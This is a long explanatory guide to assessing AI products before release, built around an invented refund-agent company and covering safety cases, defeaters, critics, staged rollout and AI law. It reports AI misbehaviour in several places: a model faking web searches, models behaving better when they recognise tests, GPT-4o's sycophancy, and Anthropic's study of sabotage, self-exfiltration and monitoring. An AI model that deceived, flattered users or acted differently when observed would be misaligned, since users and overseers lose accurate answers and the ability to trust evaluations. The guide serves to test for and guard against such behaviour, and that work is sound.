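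The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser as a calculator and behaved as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2. The error seems to have come mainly from differences between the simulation and the real system, which simulating more conversations wouldn't have fixed. Replay can also miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

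### When the numbers mislead

All these calculations treat future inputs as random draws, but an attacker chooses them. Suppose one in 1,000 versions of a trick email gets an undeserved refund. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, a fraudster who sends 3,000 versions has a 95% chance of finding one that works. After that, the relevant failure rate is how often that one email works, which may be close to 100%. A low average failure rate therefore offers little protection, so the company should rely on a cap on total refunds.

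Tests that differ from real use can create just as much false confidence. If 2% of customers write in Portuguese and none of the 1,000 tests the agent passed were in Portuguese, it could mishandle all 1,000 Portuguese emails it receives in a month. The 150 limit would still be correct, but only for the kinds of email in the sample. Test results can also be misleading when a model recognises a test and behaves better because of it, and adding more tests it can recognise won't fix this.

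A representative sample can also go out of date. In OpenAI's data, rates of bad behaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than they changed, on average, between one model and the next, although changes to instructions and other settings may explain part of this. The refund company should sample emails from the weeks after Christmas as well as a quiet month.

Finally, clean tests count only for the version of the system that was tested. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 49.7% of the families in Humanity's First Exam with complete consistency, and Claude Fable 5.2 answered 73.7%. Settings can matter just as much, as when Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at low reasoning effort and 67.6% at its highest. If the company runs 3,000 clean tests and then switches to a cheaper setting, it can't count those tests towards the new version. It needs a new random sample, and it should repeat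 the aimed tests first because they are quick and cover the failures it already knows about.

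## Critical review inside the company and the decision to release

The refund company now has a table of assumptions, several lists of failures and a folder of test results. It still needs an argument, based on this evidence, that the agent is safe enough to release, and someone to look for flaws in that argument before release.

### A safety case on one page

Engineers write such an argument down as a safety case. According to *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), structured safety cases appeared in the 1970s and required developers to explain how a system's design and tests combined to make it safe. In the 1990s engineers began arranging the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom.

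The lead engineer and the product manager write a safety case for the refund agent. Its top claim is "Version 14 of the refund agent is safe enough to answer every email in English." The claim names the version that the company tested. It covers only English because the company hasn't tested other languages, so the software passes emails in those languages to staff. Colleagues who didn't write the case then look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a step might be wrong. The details in the table are invented.

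| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger can't learn from the agent where a customer lives | The lookup tool returned no address for any of 100 orders | The tool returns the courier's tracking link, and the tracking page shows the address | True. The engineer removes the link and checks every other field |
| Wrong refunds can't cost more than $10,000 in a day | The payment tool rejected every request above the daily cap | The engineer ran that test before she rewrote the tool to convert currencies | False alarm. She repeats the test on version 14, and the cap holds |
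| A person sees every report of an injury within one working day | Since the software began copying staff on words such as "burn", all 30 new test reports have reached them | Thirty successes can't support "every" | True. Staff will read all of the first 1,000 conversations, and the top claim now covers only those |

The warehouse manager spotted the tracking link, having opened hundreds of them. The engineer's evidence that the tool returned no addresses was accurate, but she had checked only the address field.

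*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by what they attack, and the table has one of each type. The tracking link is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the claim itself is false. The outdated test is an undermining defeater, a reason to doubt the evidence. The complaint about "every" is an undercutting defeater, a reason to think the claim doesn't follow even if the evidence is sound. By the rule of three, an agent that passes 30 tests without a failure could still miss about one injury report in ten.

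The step from the sub-claims to the top claim can also fail. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true. Here that requires a further claim, that the three sub-claims cover everything that matters. A support assistant points out that they don't, because the case never mentions customers whom the agent wrongly refuses, although the company listed that loss at the start of its STPA. The case's writers add a fourth sub-claim, that every refused customer can reach a member of staff, and now have to find evidence for it.

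### What a doubt does to the case

A reviewer often senses a problem before being able to describe it. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, therefore let anyone attach a doubt to any part of the argument, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". A doubt is a defeater that nobody has investigated yet. Until someone investigates it, the claim it points to and every claim that depends on that one, up to the top of the argument, count as unsupported. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the same rule to the most advanced AI systems.

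The team can refute a defeater, as the engineer did by repeating her test, or accept that it is right and change the system or the argument. If the flaw is small enough, the team can instead knowingly accept it as a residual risk. The refund company might do this with replies that are too long, but not with missed injury reports. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest keeping resolved defeaters as notes. If somebody proposes putting tracking links back into the agent's replies in six months, the team can then look up why they were removed.

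The main attraction of this rule is that it puts the work on whoever wants to release. It need not let one nervous colleague block a release forever, because Bloomfield and Rushby's standard requires only that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. It allows small doubts that people have examined and accepted. A company can also set a time limit. At the refund company, someone with a vague doubt could have two days to work with one other person and try to turn it into something they can check.

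Some safety engineers measure confidence in a safety argument by counting how many objections to it, called defeaters, they have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score written as 4|5 when a team has resolved four of its five defeaters, and notes that several researchers have criticised it. One problem is that the score is the same whether the unresolved defeater is about a spelling mistake or a leaked address. A team could also raise its score by thinking up objections that are easy to resolve.

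It's more useful to ask whether each piece of evidence can tell a true claim from a false one. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim. If c is the claim and e the evidence, its value is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

The company's trial of ten fast refunds would have gone the same way whether or not the payment firm pays slow refunds twice, so both probabilities are about 1 and the measure is 0. If the test with a delayed confirmation has a 95% chance of showing a single payment when the claim is true and a 5% chance when it is false, the measure is 0.9, close to its maximum of 1. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend putting numbers on these probabilities. Judging them as low, medium or high is enough to expose evidence that would look the same either way.

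### Appointed critics and real ones

Many companies appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the plan. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of the early experiments found that this led to better decisions than an expert's unopposed advice. *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, describes past research as favouring both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared the two methods in 25 groups with a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan.

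The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that anyone can assign dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) includes her account of two experiments. In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Everyone favoured a low sum. The messages each participant saw from the other three were scripted, and one of the three sometimes argued for a high sum. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion, while others read the same arguments knowing that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

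Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending the view they already held. This may explain why appointing a critic left teams more confident in some of the studies that Artner and colleagues cited.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter, and participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Even when everybody knew that the devil's advocate believed the position she was arguing, she was no more useful than one who believed the opposite. Only the sincere dissenter, whom nobody had asked to play a part, led people to propose more and better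 solutions.

These results don't contradict Schwenk's, because he compared an appointed critic with no critic, while Nemeth mainly wanted to compare an appointed critic with a sincere one. Her experiments measured people's thoughts and proposals, not whether a decision turned out well, and typed messages from a stranger are a poor substitute for an argument with a colleague. Still, a company that can find a real doubter should prefer that person to an appointed critic.

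Suppose five people at the refund company will decide on the release: the founder, the lead engineer, the product manager, the finance manager and the support lead. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview with Schlitz, Nemeth says that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90% of the time. So before anyone speaks, the five should separately write down whether they would release on Monday and what worries them most. If the support lead writes "no", she should present her case at length. The founder shouldn't thank her for playing devil's advocate, since in the experiment that label was enough to remove the benefit.

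If all five write "yes", they should ask the people who weren't in the room. The warehouse manager and the support assistant had already found two of the defeaters above. Nemeth advises looking for people who see the problem differently, which a mix of ages or backgrounds doesn't guarantee.

There may still be nobody who objects. Nemeth describes an investment firm, Finchwood Capital, where anyone who decides to buy a share must then spend several days writing about why the decision is wrong, and answer questions about what they wrote. She considers this about as close to real dissent as a procedure can get, though she cites no experiment on it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar exercise, a "countercase" for the opposite of the top claim. At the refund company, the product manager could spend a day writing the case for "Version 14 is not safe to release", using the same test results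 as evidence.

Objecting to a release can be awkward in a team of five, because the objector has to keep working with the other four. Nemeth found that dissent makes other people think more broadly even when the dissenter is wrong, so the founder shouldn't judge a critic by how many of their objections turn out to be right.

### Anthropic's stress-testing team

Large developers can assign a whole team to critique their systems. In 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a framework for formal internal audits of AI with five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection.

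Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team had the task of critiquing *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report assessed the risk that the company's models would commit sabotage, such as tampering with safety research or stealing a copy of themselves. It focused on Claude Opus 4 and judged the risk of a model contributing to a catastrophe in this way to be very low but not negligible.

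The stress-testing team had access to the same information as the people who wrote the report. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) says the team checked the facts, did its own analysis of many of the results and wrote a critique. The team disagreed with some of the framing but endorsed the conclusion, as did the outside evaluator METR in a separate review. Anthropic published the critique alongside the report. Bowman and colleagues also acknowledged that they did not accept every concern and that more time might have settled some of the disagreements.

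The work led to a substantially revised account of how sabotage might happen. It also led Anthropic to change its training to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. Some of the most useful findings came from gathering facts. Bowman says that most of the last several months went into talking to hundreds of people about what would happen if a model did something strange: who would see it, whom they would tell and how quickly anyone would respond. Anthropic found a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking. The argument that sabotage was unlikely turned out to depend on those permissions for two or three of the nine routes to catastrophe in the report.

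Anthropic also had to revise its planned argument when applying it to real systems. It had intended to show separately that its models couldn't commit serious sabotage, that they wouldn't want to, and that staff would catch them if they tried. Bowman concluded that none of these three arguments was strong enough alone. Without monitoring, for example, current models could already do "a lot of quite scary things". Anthropic replaced the three arguments with a few dozen smaller claims and worked out how these applied to each route.

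The review came too late to affect the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic finished the main draft for reviewers on 20 August and published the report on 28 October (Anthropic, 2025). A severe critique could still have changed how Anthropic ran the model. The report was a practice run, and Bowman wants Anthropic to produce later ones much faster. The reviewers also worked for the company whose safety they were judging, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their objections.

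Outside readers can't judge what a company has blacked out of a report. In its 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that the stress-testing team and technical employees more broadly can read the redacted text, and that it asks reviewers whether each redaction is appropriate.

A nine-person company can't afford such a team, but it can copy how the team worked. The reviewer gets the same files as the authors, repeats some of the tests and signs a separate page that the authors can answer but not edit. The reviewer should also ask Bowman's questions about a Saturday night, such as who would see it before Monday if the agent started promising refunds of $900.

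### Claude's review of a report about Claude

For its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic also used an AI model as an internal critic. The Next Web reports that the company gave an instance of Claude Mythos 5 access to its internal Slack channels, documents and code. In a review that took 24 minutes, Claude checked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily hid anything the company knew.

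Claude opened the review by disclosing a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It judged the draft candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. The first was that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and the second was that the report relied on the faulty mechanism for keeping data out of training. The third was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident when it could have published a less detailed version. Claude considered this incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended.

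Claude also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the official risk level, which readers could not have learned from the final rating. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, it would have been worth addressing the first two in more detail. It published the report anyway and included the criticisms.

The conflict of interest is serious because the review would be least reliable if Claude models had hidden aims, which is the report's main concern. A Claude reviewer might protect those aims. Even a well-behaved reviewer could share the blind spots of the model it is assessing. So a favourable verdict from Claude adds very little. Its criticisms are more useful because staff can check them against the company's records without having to trust the reviewer.

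The refund company can use a model in the same limited way. It gives a model from another supplier the safety case and the full test log, with customers' data removed, and asks it to list every sentence in the case that sounds more reassuring than the log. An employee then checks each answer against the log. This takes an hour or two, and the company should do it at least a week before the decision so it has time to act on the answers.

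### The GPT-4o release

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

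Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Among the experienced staff who talked to the model, some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and its written rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but its pre-release tests did not include one for it.

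A few people were uneasy about the update, but its numbers were good, and OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The company later called this decision "the wrong call".

The A/B test was much weaker evidence than it looked. Users would probably like a helpful model, but they would also like a sycophantic one, at least for a few days. On Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, their approval would score close to 0 as evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic. OpenAI's A/B tests also measure thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the company had just trained the model to earn more of them, so a good score was partly a sign that the training had worked.

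Bloomfield and colleagues would have treated "it feels slightly off" as a doubt that leaves the top claim unsupported until someone investigates. In a short investigation, testers could have written 50 messages in which a user proposes something unwise, such as stopping a prescribed medicine, and compared the old model's answers with the new one's.

The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have felt uneasy about models that then caused no trouble, so we can't conclude from this case that every such feeling should stop a release. But the case does show that when testers have doubts about something nobody measured, good results on other tests don't resolve them.

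After this, OpenAI began treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is people's impressions and the A/B results look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy and planned to let volunteers try some models early. It said it would announce even subtle updates, because it had concluded that no release is "small". The change to the release criteria matters most, because better tests would catch sycophancy next time but might miss a different problem.

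### Rules for the decision

The refund company can turn these cases into rules, and it should agree on them before it sees the final results, because people easily explain away a bad number once a launch depends on it. The Next Web reports that one of Anthropic's thresholds for weapons risk used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report says that Anthropic's models may significantly help threat actors but don't meet the new threshold.

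There may be good reasons for the new wording. thezvi says Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made good decisions about which models to release, but he now expects developers to adjust any threshold that a seemingly harmless model crosses. He argues that they should honour a threshold even when they think a case shouldn't count, because otherwise it isn't a commitment. He still wants thresholds to be changeable, because a company that could never relax a rule would avoid setting strict ones. The refund company can meet both concerns by letting anyone propose a looser criterion at any time, but applying it only from the following release.

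Its criteria also cover how quickly the agent takes on more work.

| Stage | What staff check | What must be true before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 conversations | All of them, on the same day | No leaked details, no missed injury report, and at least 98 in 100 refund decisions correct |
| Next 10,000 | 500 chosen at random, and every complaint | The same, and no day on which refunds reached the cap |
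| All emails in English | 200 a week | If a check fails, the agent returns to the previous stage |

A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of not appearing in the first stage, so this stage does more to limit harm than to prove the agent safe. It may also include only two or three injury reports, so the support lead sends 300 more test reports, written by several people, before the second stage. If staff receive all 300, the agent probably misses no more than one injury report in 100.

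OpenAI's A/B test was also a small first stage, but it missed the sycophancy because nobody was measuring it. Each stage needs someone to look for the specific harms in the safety case, as well as for signs that customers are happy.

One named person must be able to say no to the release. If the decision belongs to "the team", everyone can assume somebody else would have objected. At the refund company this person is the support lead, who didn't write the safety case and will have to deal with the customers if it is wrong. The founder, who owns the company, could still overrule her. A small company can't really prevent that, but it can require the founder to do it in writing and give a reason.

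The decision itself should fit on half a page. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, call such a document a sentencing statement, and allow no unrefuted defeaters in the case except those the company has identified as residual risks. The refund company's might read:

> We are releasing version 14 for 1,000 conversations in English. We accept that some replies will be too long and that a few customers will have to ask twice for the right amount. The finance manager would have waited until January, because the daily cap has never been through a Christmas rush. She would change her mind if the cap held through one busy weekend. The support lead agrees to the release and can stop it at any time.

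Recording the finance manager's objection takes almost no effort and lets the company check it against what happens. Her colleagues can't later misremember the decision as unanimous if the cap fails in December, and she learns something about her own judgment if it holds.

The last rule is to test the rollback process before anyone needs it. OpenAI began its rollout on a Thursday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so each extra day affected many people.

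The refund company's plan is to switch the agent off and have people answer the emails. At 50,000 conversations a month and five minutes each, that is about 139 hours of work a day, or 17 people working full time, and the company has nine employees. An outside call centre answers most of its emails now, but the founder had planned to end that contract on the day of the release. The company needs to keep the contract until the agent has run at full volume for a few months. It also needs to switch the agent off for one ordinary Tuesday morning to check whether the emails reach the call centre.

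## What a young company can do alone and when it needs outside experts

The refund company has paid for no outside advice except from a lawyer who checked its refund policy. That was a sensible start, because a small team knows its whole product and can often fix a fault on the day someone finds it. The warehouse manager could see without a briefing that a tracking link gives away an address, and the engineer could remove the link herself. One engineer could also list every route to the company's model in ten minutes. Knowing the whole product gets harder as a company grows. Anthropic's filters, for example, failed to cover its contractors for eleven months.

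The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the largest models, also treats outside assessment as a supplement to internal work. It points out that internal teams know their systems and development processes deeply.

### The hours a small team needs

The table estimates the time for one release of the refund agent. The figures are invented, but they follow the sessions described earlier.

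| Work | Who does it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One-page description and assumptions table | Three people for an afternoon | 12 |
| Premortem | Eight people for an hour | 8 |
| Checking commands and data flows | Three people for an afternoon | 12 |
| Past incidents, published lists and AI models | Two people for six hours | 12 |
| Tests, including 500 replayed emails | Two people for 30 hours | 60 |
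| Comparing two reviewers' lists | Two people for two hours | 4 |
| Safety case | Two writers for a day, one person for a day on the countercase, and 12 hours of review | 36 |

The work takes 144 hours in total, or 16 for each of the nine employees. It costs $9,000 at the wages assumed earlier, $5,000 for two people for a week. The company could finish in two weeks and still run its shop. These figures exclude repairs, which can take longer than finding the problems. The warehouse check, for example, might take six weeks to build.

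More hours won't help with everything. If nobody on staff knows how payment fraud works, they won't learn it by examining the agent for another week.

### What companies do in practice

Many companies seem to skip the internal work too. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) surveyed product managers about generative AI and found that about 80% had adopted at least one responsible practice. But only 25.4% had audited an AI tool, and 14.2% had done red teaming or other adversarial testing. More had taken a training course (42.6%) or asked about a model's data and limitations (38.3%). In interviews, some described "gutchecks" of a model's output.

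The survey asked individuals, so a respondent's colleague may have done the testing, and it wasn't limited to start-ups. Still, its results fit the interviews by Gao and colleagues, in which few developers had started by working out what was sensitive about their application. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed five years of research and found that practitioners had limited training, uneven support from their employers and few methods that fitted their daily work.

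A young company should do its own analysis before hiring an outside expert. Otherwise it will pay the expert to spend the first day asking what the agent can do and who can switch it off.

### Six questions

A yes to any of these questions means that the company should look for outside help. The kind of help depends on the question.

| Question | Help to look for |
|---|---|
| Is the worst failure grave or irreversible? | Someone who tries to cause that failure before release |
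| Is there a kind of failure that nobody on the team would recognise? | A practitioner in that field |
| Does testing need hazardous or classified knowledge? | A specialist organisation that may lawfully hold it |
| Does everyone who judges the result gain from release? | A reviewer who gains nothing from it |
| Must customers, insurers or regulators rely on the result? | An assessor whom they have agreed to accept |
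| Does the law demand it? | The kind of assessor that the law names |

The first question is how bad a failure would be rather than how likely it is, because a small team can't run enough tests to measure low probabilities.

Staff can't easily tell which mistakes they would miss, so the company should test them. It can ask a practitioner in the relevant field to write ten conversations, five of which contain a serious mistake, and see whether staff can pick out the five. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 252 chance of choosing the right five. If staff miss two, they shouldn't be marking the agent's real conversations in that field.

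Hazardous knowledge is mostly a problem for developers of large models, but it can affect a start-up too. Suppose a small company wants to test whether its image generator can produce sexual images of children. A successful attack would create illegal material. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has banned AI systems that lack adequate safeguards against such images, though it states that the ban shouldn't prevent legitimate red teaming. But criminal law differs between countries, so the company needs a lawyer before it runs the test, and probably a specialist to run it.

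To work out who gains, the founder can list everyone who will judge the results and write down what each would lose if the release were delayed by three months. In most start-ups, everyone on the list owns shares or depends on the next investment for their salary.

When customers or insurers must rely on an assessment, the company should ask them what kind they would accept before paying for one. A retailer's security team may want a penetration test, in which outsiders try to break into a system, rather than a professor's opinion of the safety case.

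The company can turn its answers into a decision in four steps:

1. Start with the law. If the law demands an outside assessment, the other answers can't excuse the company from it.
2. For every other yes, try to change the product until the answer is no. Removing addresses from the lookup tool was a change of this kind.
3. If the answer is still yes, write down the claim that most needs checking and buy the smallest piece of help that could show it to be false.
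4. If the company can't find or afford that help, release the product without the feature that needs it. If the product is useless without that feature, don't release it yet.

The company should repeat the questions when it adds a permission, enters a new country or sells to a new kind of customer.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. A system's use determines whether it is high-risk, so a two-person company can have a high-risk one.

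The Act lists some of these uses, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. For most of them, the provider checks its own system and documents against the Act and signs a declaration, a procedure called "internal control". The main exception is biometrics, such as recognising faces at a distance, where the provider may need a check by a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority.

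Other high-risk systems are safety components of products that already have their own EU rules, such as medical devices. The provider follows the procedure for that product, which may require a notified body to take part. A manufacturer that was allowed to assess its own product can still do so after adding AI, if it has applied official standards covering all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. So even under this law, many high-risk systems never need an outside assessor.

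The European Union also postponed these duties in July 2026, less than a week before the original deadline. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products. Most systems on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives a company a reason to release early and avoid major design changes.

Small companies got several kinds of relief:

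- They can supply technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept.
- They can simplify parts of their quality management system, a relief that previously covered only the very smallest firms. A start-up with a large corporate shareholder may not qualify.
- They get priority in any EU-level "sandbox" that the AI Office sets up. In a sandbox, a company tests its system under a regulator's supervision before release.

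Some of this relief extends to "small mid-caps", which a Council of the European Union document describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. ACT, a trade group that had argued that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies, says in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) that the changes address several of its members' concerns. The relief is mostly from paperwork, because providers of any size must still reach the level of protection the Act requires.

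The refund agent isn't high-risk, but if the company sells in the EU, it has other duties, including telling customers that they are dealing with an AI system unless this is obvious. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator, confirms that the EU did not postpone this duty.

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for these models in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers models that could pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers who sign that chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified.

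American states have set higher thresholds. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of their duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table shows what these laws require of large developers and includes a voluntary scheme open to companies of any size.

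| Law | Outside assessment | Starts |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Optional, but the developer must report how far it involved outside evaluators | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Independent audit every year | 1 January 2028 for audits |
| California SB 813 | Voluntary, by organisations that the state has designated | State must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028 |

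SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), says that lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. New York's version, the State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same thresholds. Earlier drafts of the New York law included a third-party audit, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

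That makes Illinois the exception. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state to mandate independent audits of these developers. These audits are narrow, though. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors confirm whether a company has complied with its own standards. A developer that promised little could therefore still pass.

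SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an auditor. A company that does can cite the audit in court if someone sues over harm from its AI system, but the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) makes the audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. California's governor signed a companion bill the same day. According to CIO Dive, it creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

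A start-up outside these categories should search for laws about its particular use. FPF's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that state lawmakers had moved from broad AI laws towards laws for specific uses, and that only about 9% of the bills it tracked became law.

### Three companies

Two more invented companies show how the answers differ. One has twenty employees and is using a model bought from another company to build a chatbot for adults with anxiety or low mood. The other is a new laboratory with sixty employees, $20 million in revenue and much more from investors. It is training its own model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

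| Question | Refund agent | Mental-health chatbot | New laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grave or irreversible failure? | Yes, a leaked address or a missed injury report | Yes, a suicide | Yes, help with a weapon |
| Failure nobody would recognise? | Yes, in payment fraud | Yes, in clinical care | Yes, in biology |
| Hazardous or classified knowledge? | No | No | Yes |
| Do all the judges gain from release? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
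| Must others rely on the result? | Not yet | Yes, clinics that recommend it | Yes, companies that build on the model |
| Does the law demand it? | No | Possibly, depending on its claims | Not in the US, but the EU code asks for it |

The refund company has made the most serious failures less likely by redesigning its agent. It still needs someone who understands fraud and someone to attack the agent through the real mailbox.

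The company can ask the supervisor at its outside call centre to review the agent, since she gains nothing from its release. She has read thousands of complaints, and she will lose a contract if the agent succeeds. That makes her a poor judge of whether to release the agent, but it gives her good reason to look for faults, and staff can check each one she reports. She could read 100 of the agent's replies in a morning and write some injury reports in the words real customers use.

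**The chatbot company** needs clinicians from the start. Suppose a user writes that she has hardly eaten for three days and feels proud of her self-control, and the chatbot praises her determination. An engineer might find the answer warm and supportive and miss that it encourages an eating disorder, which a clinician would recognize. Users' ratings would be an unreliable guide, as they were for GPT-4o.

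Two clinicians could each mark 300 test conversations in 50 hours of combined work, at five minutes per conversation. Even if they found no mistakes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, by the rule of three. At that rate, if 500 users a month mentioned suicide, five could get a harmful reply. The company should therefore have the software pass those conversations to trained people instead of relying on the model, however well it did in the tests.

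Whether the law requires outside experts depends on what the company says its product does. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) bars companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. In the EU, a chatbot sold as a treatment for depression may count as a medical device and need review by a notified body. In California, two bills on children's safety would require independent audits of companion chatbots. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker August 2026* (2026) shows that each had passed one chamber by August, so the company needs to check their current status.

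The state laws on large models wouldn't help this company's users. They define a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, which leaves out a chatbot that harms people one at a time.

The new laboratory needs outside experts because its engineers can't judge whether an answer about growing a virus would work, and they shouldn't test it themselves. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessment may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where developers may lack the data or expertise. It also says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, so the laboratory should book them months ahead. Outsiders who review the design of its tests are most useful early, when the laboratory can still change the tests.

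American law requires little of this company. With $20 million in revenue, it counts as a "frontier developer" in California but not a large one. It must publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It doesn't have to publish a safety framework or say whether any outsider tested the model. Illinois won't require an audit until the company's revenue passes $500 million.

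Revenue is a poor measure of danger because a company with few customers can train a model that is as capable of helping someone build a weapon as a richer competitor's. California's lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. The EU code has no revenue threshold, so it is a better guide for a young company than the American laws.

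### Cheaper kinds of help

A company like the refund company can get an outside assessment that is cheaper than a formal audit. The table compares six options, with rough estimates of the time they take.

| Help | Outsiders' time | Likely to find | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paid expert | One day | Mistakes that staff can't recognise | Problems outside the examples the expert reads |
| A review swap with another company | One day from each company | Weak arguments and unstated assumptions | Faults that both companies share |
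| A penetration test | Three to five days | Ways to steal data or money | Ordinary mistakes, such as wrong refusals |
| A user panel | An hour from each of ten customers | Confusing replies and unexpected requests | Rare failures and deliberate attacks |
| A bug bounty | Open-ended | Tricks that one tester wouldn't think of | Flaws that are worth more to a thief |
| The model supplier's documents | None | Known weaknesses of the model | Faults in the company's own prompt and tools |

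A day with an expert is usually the best first purchase because staff can't make up for missing knowledge by working harder. The company should ask the expert to grade 40 conversations before seeing the company's own grades. If a fraud analyst finds six bad refunds among conversations that staff had passed, staff probably passed similar mistakes in the other tests too. The company then needs a rule from the analyst that staff can apply themselves.

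In a review swap, two young companies criticise each other's safety cases, which costs each of them a day's wages. Both may go easy in the hope of getting the same treatment. Exchanging written criticisms at the same moment reduces this risk, because neither company can soften its review in return for a kind one. The two also shouldn't be competitors, because each will see the other's weaknesses.

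**Penetration testers** often specialise in ordinary software, so the company should ask whether they have attacked an AI agent. A tester who checks passwords and servers may never think of writing "your colleague approved this" in an email. The tester also needs real orders to target, which employees can place for the test.

**A user panel** gives weak evidence about rare failures. If ten customers each have five conversations with the agent and nothing goes wrong, up to 6% of conversations could still fail. But customers will ask for things that employees never considered, which is a good reason to invite some who write in Portuguese before the company opens the agent to other languages. The chatbot company should recruit people who have recovered from the problems its chatbot deals with, and have a clinician present.

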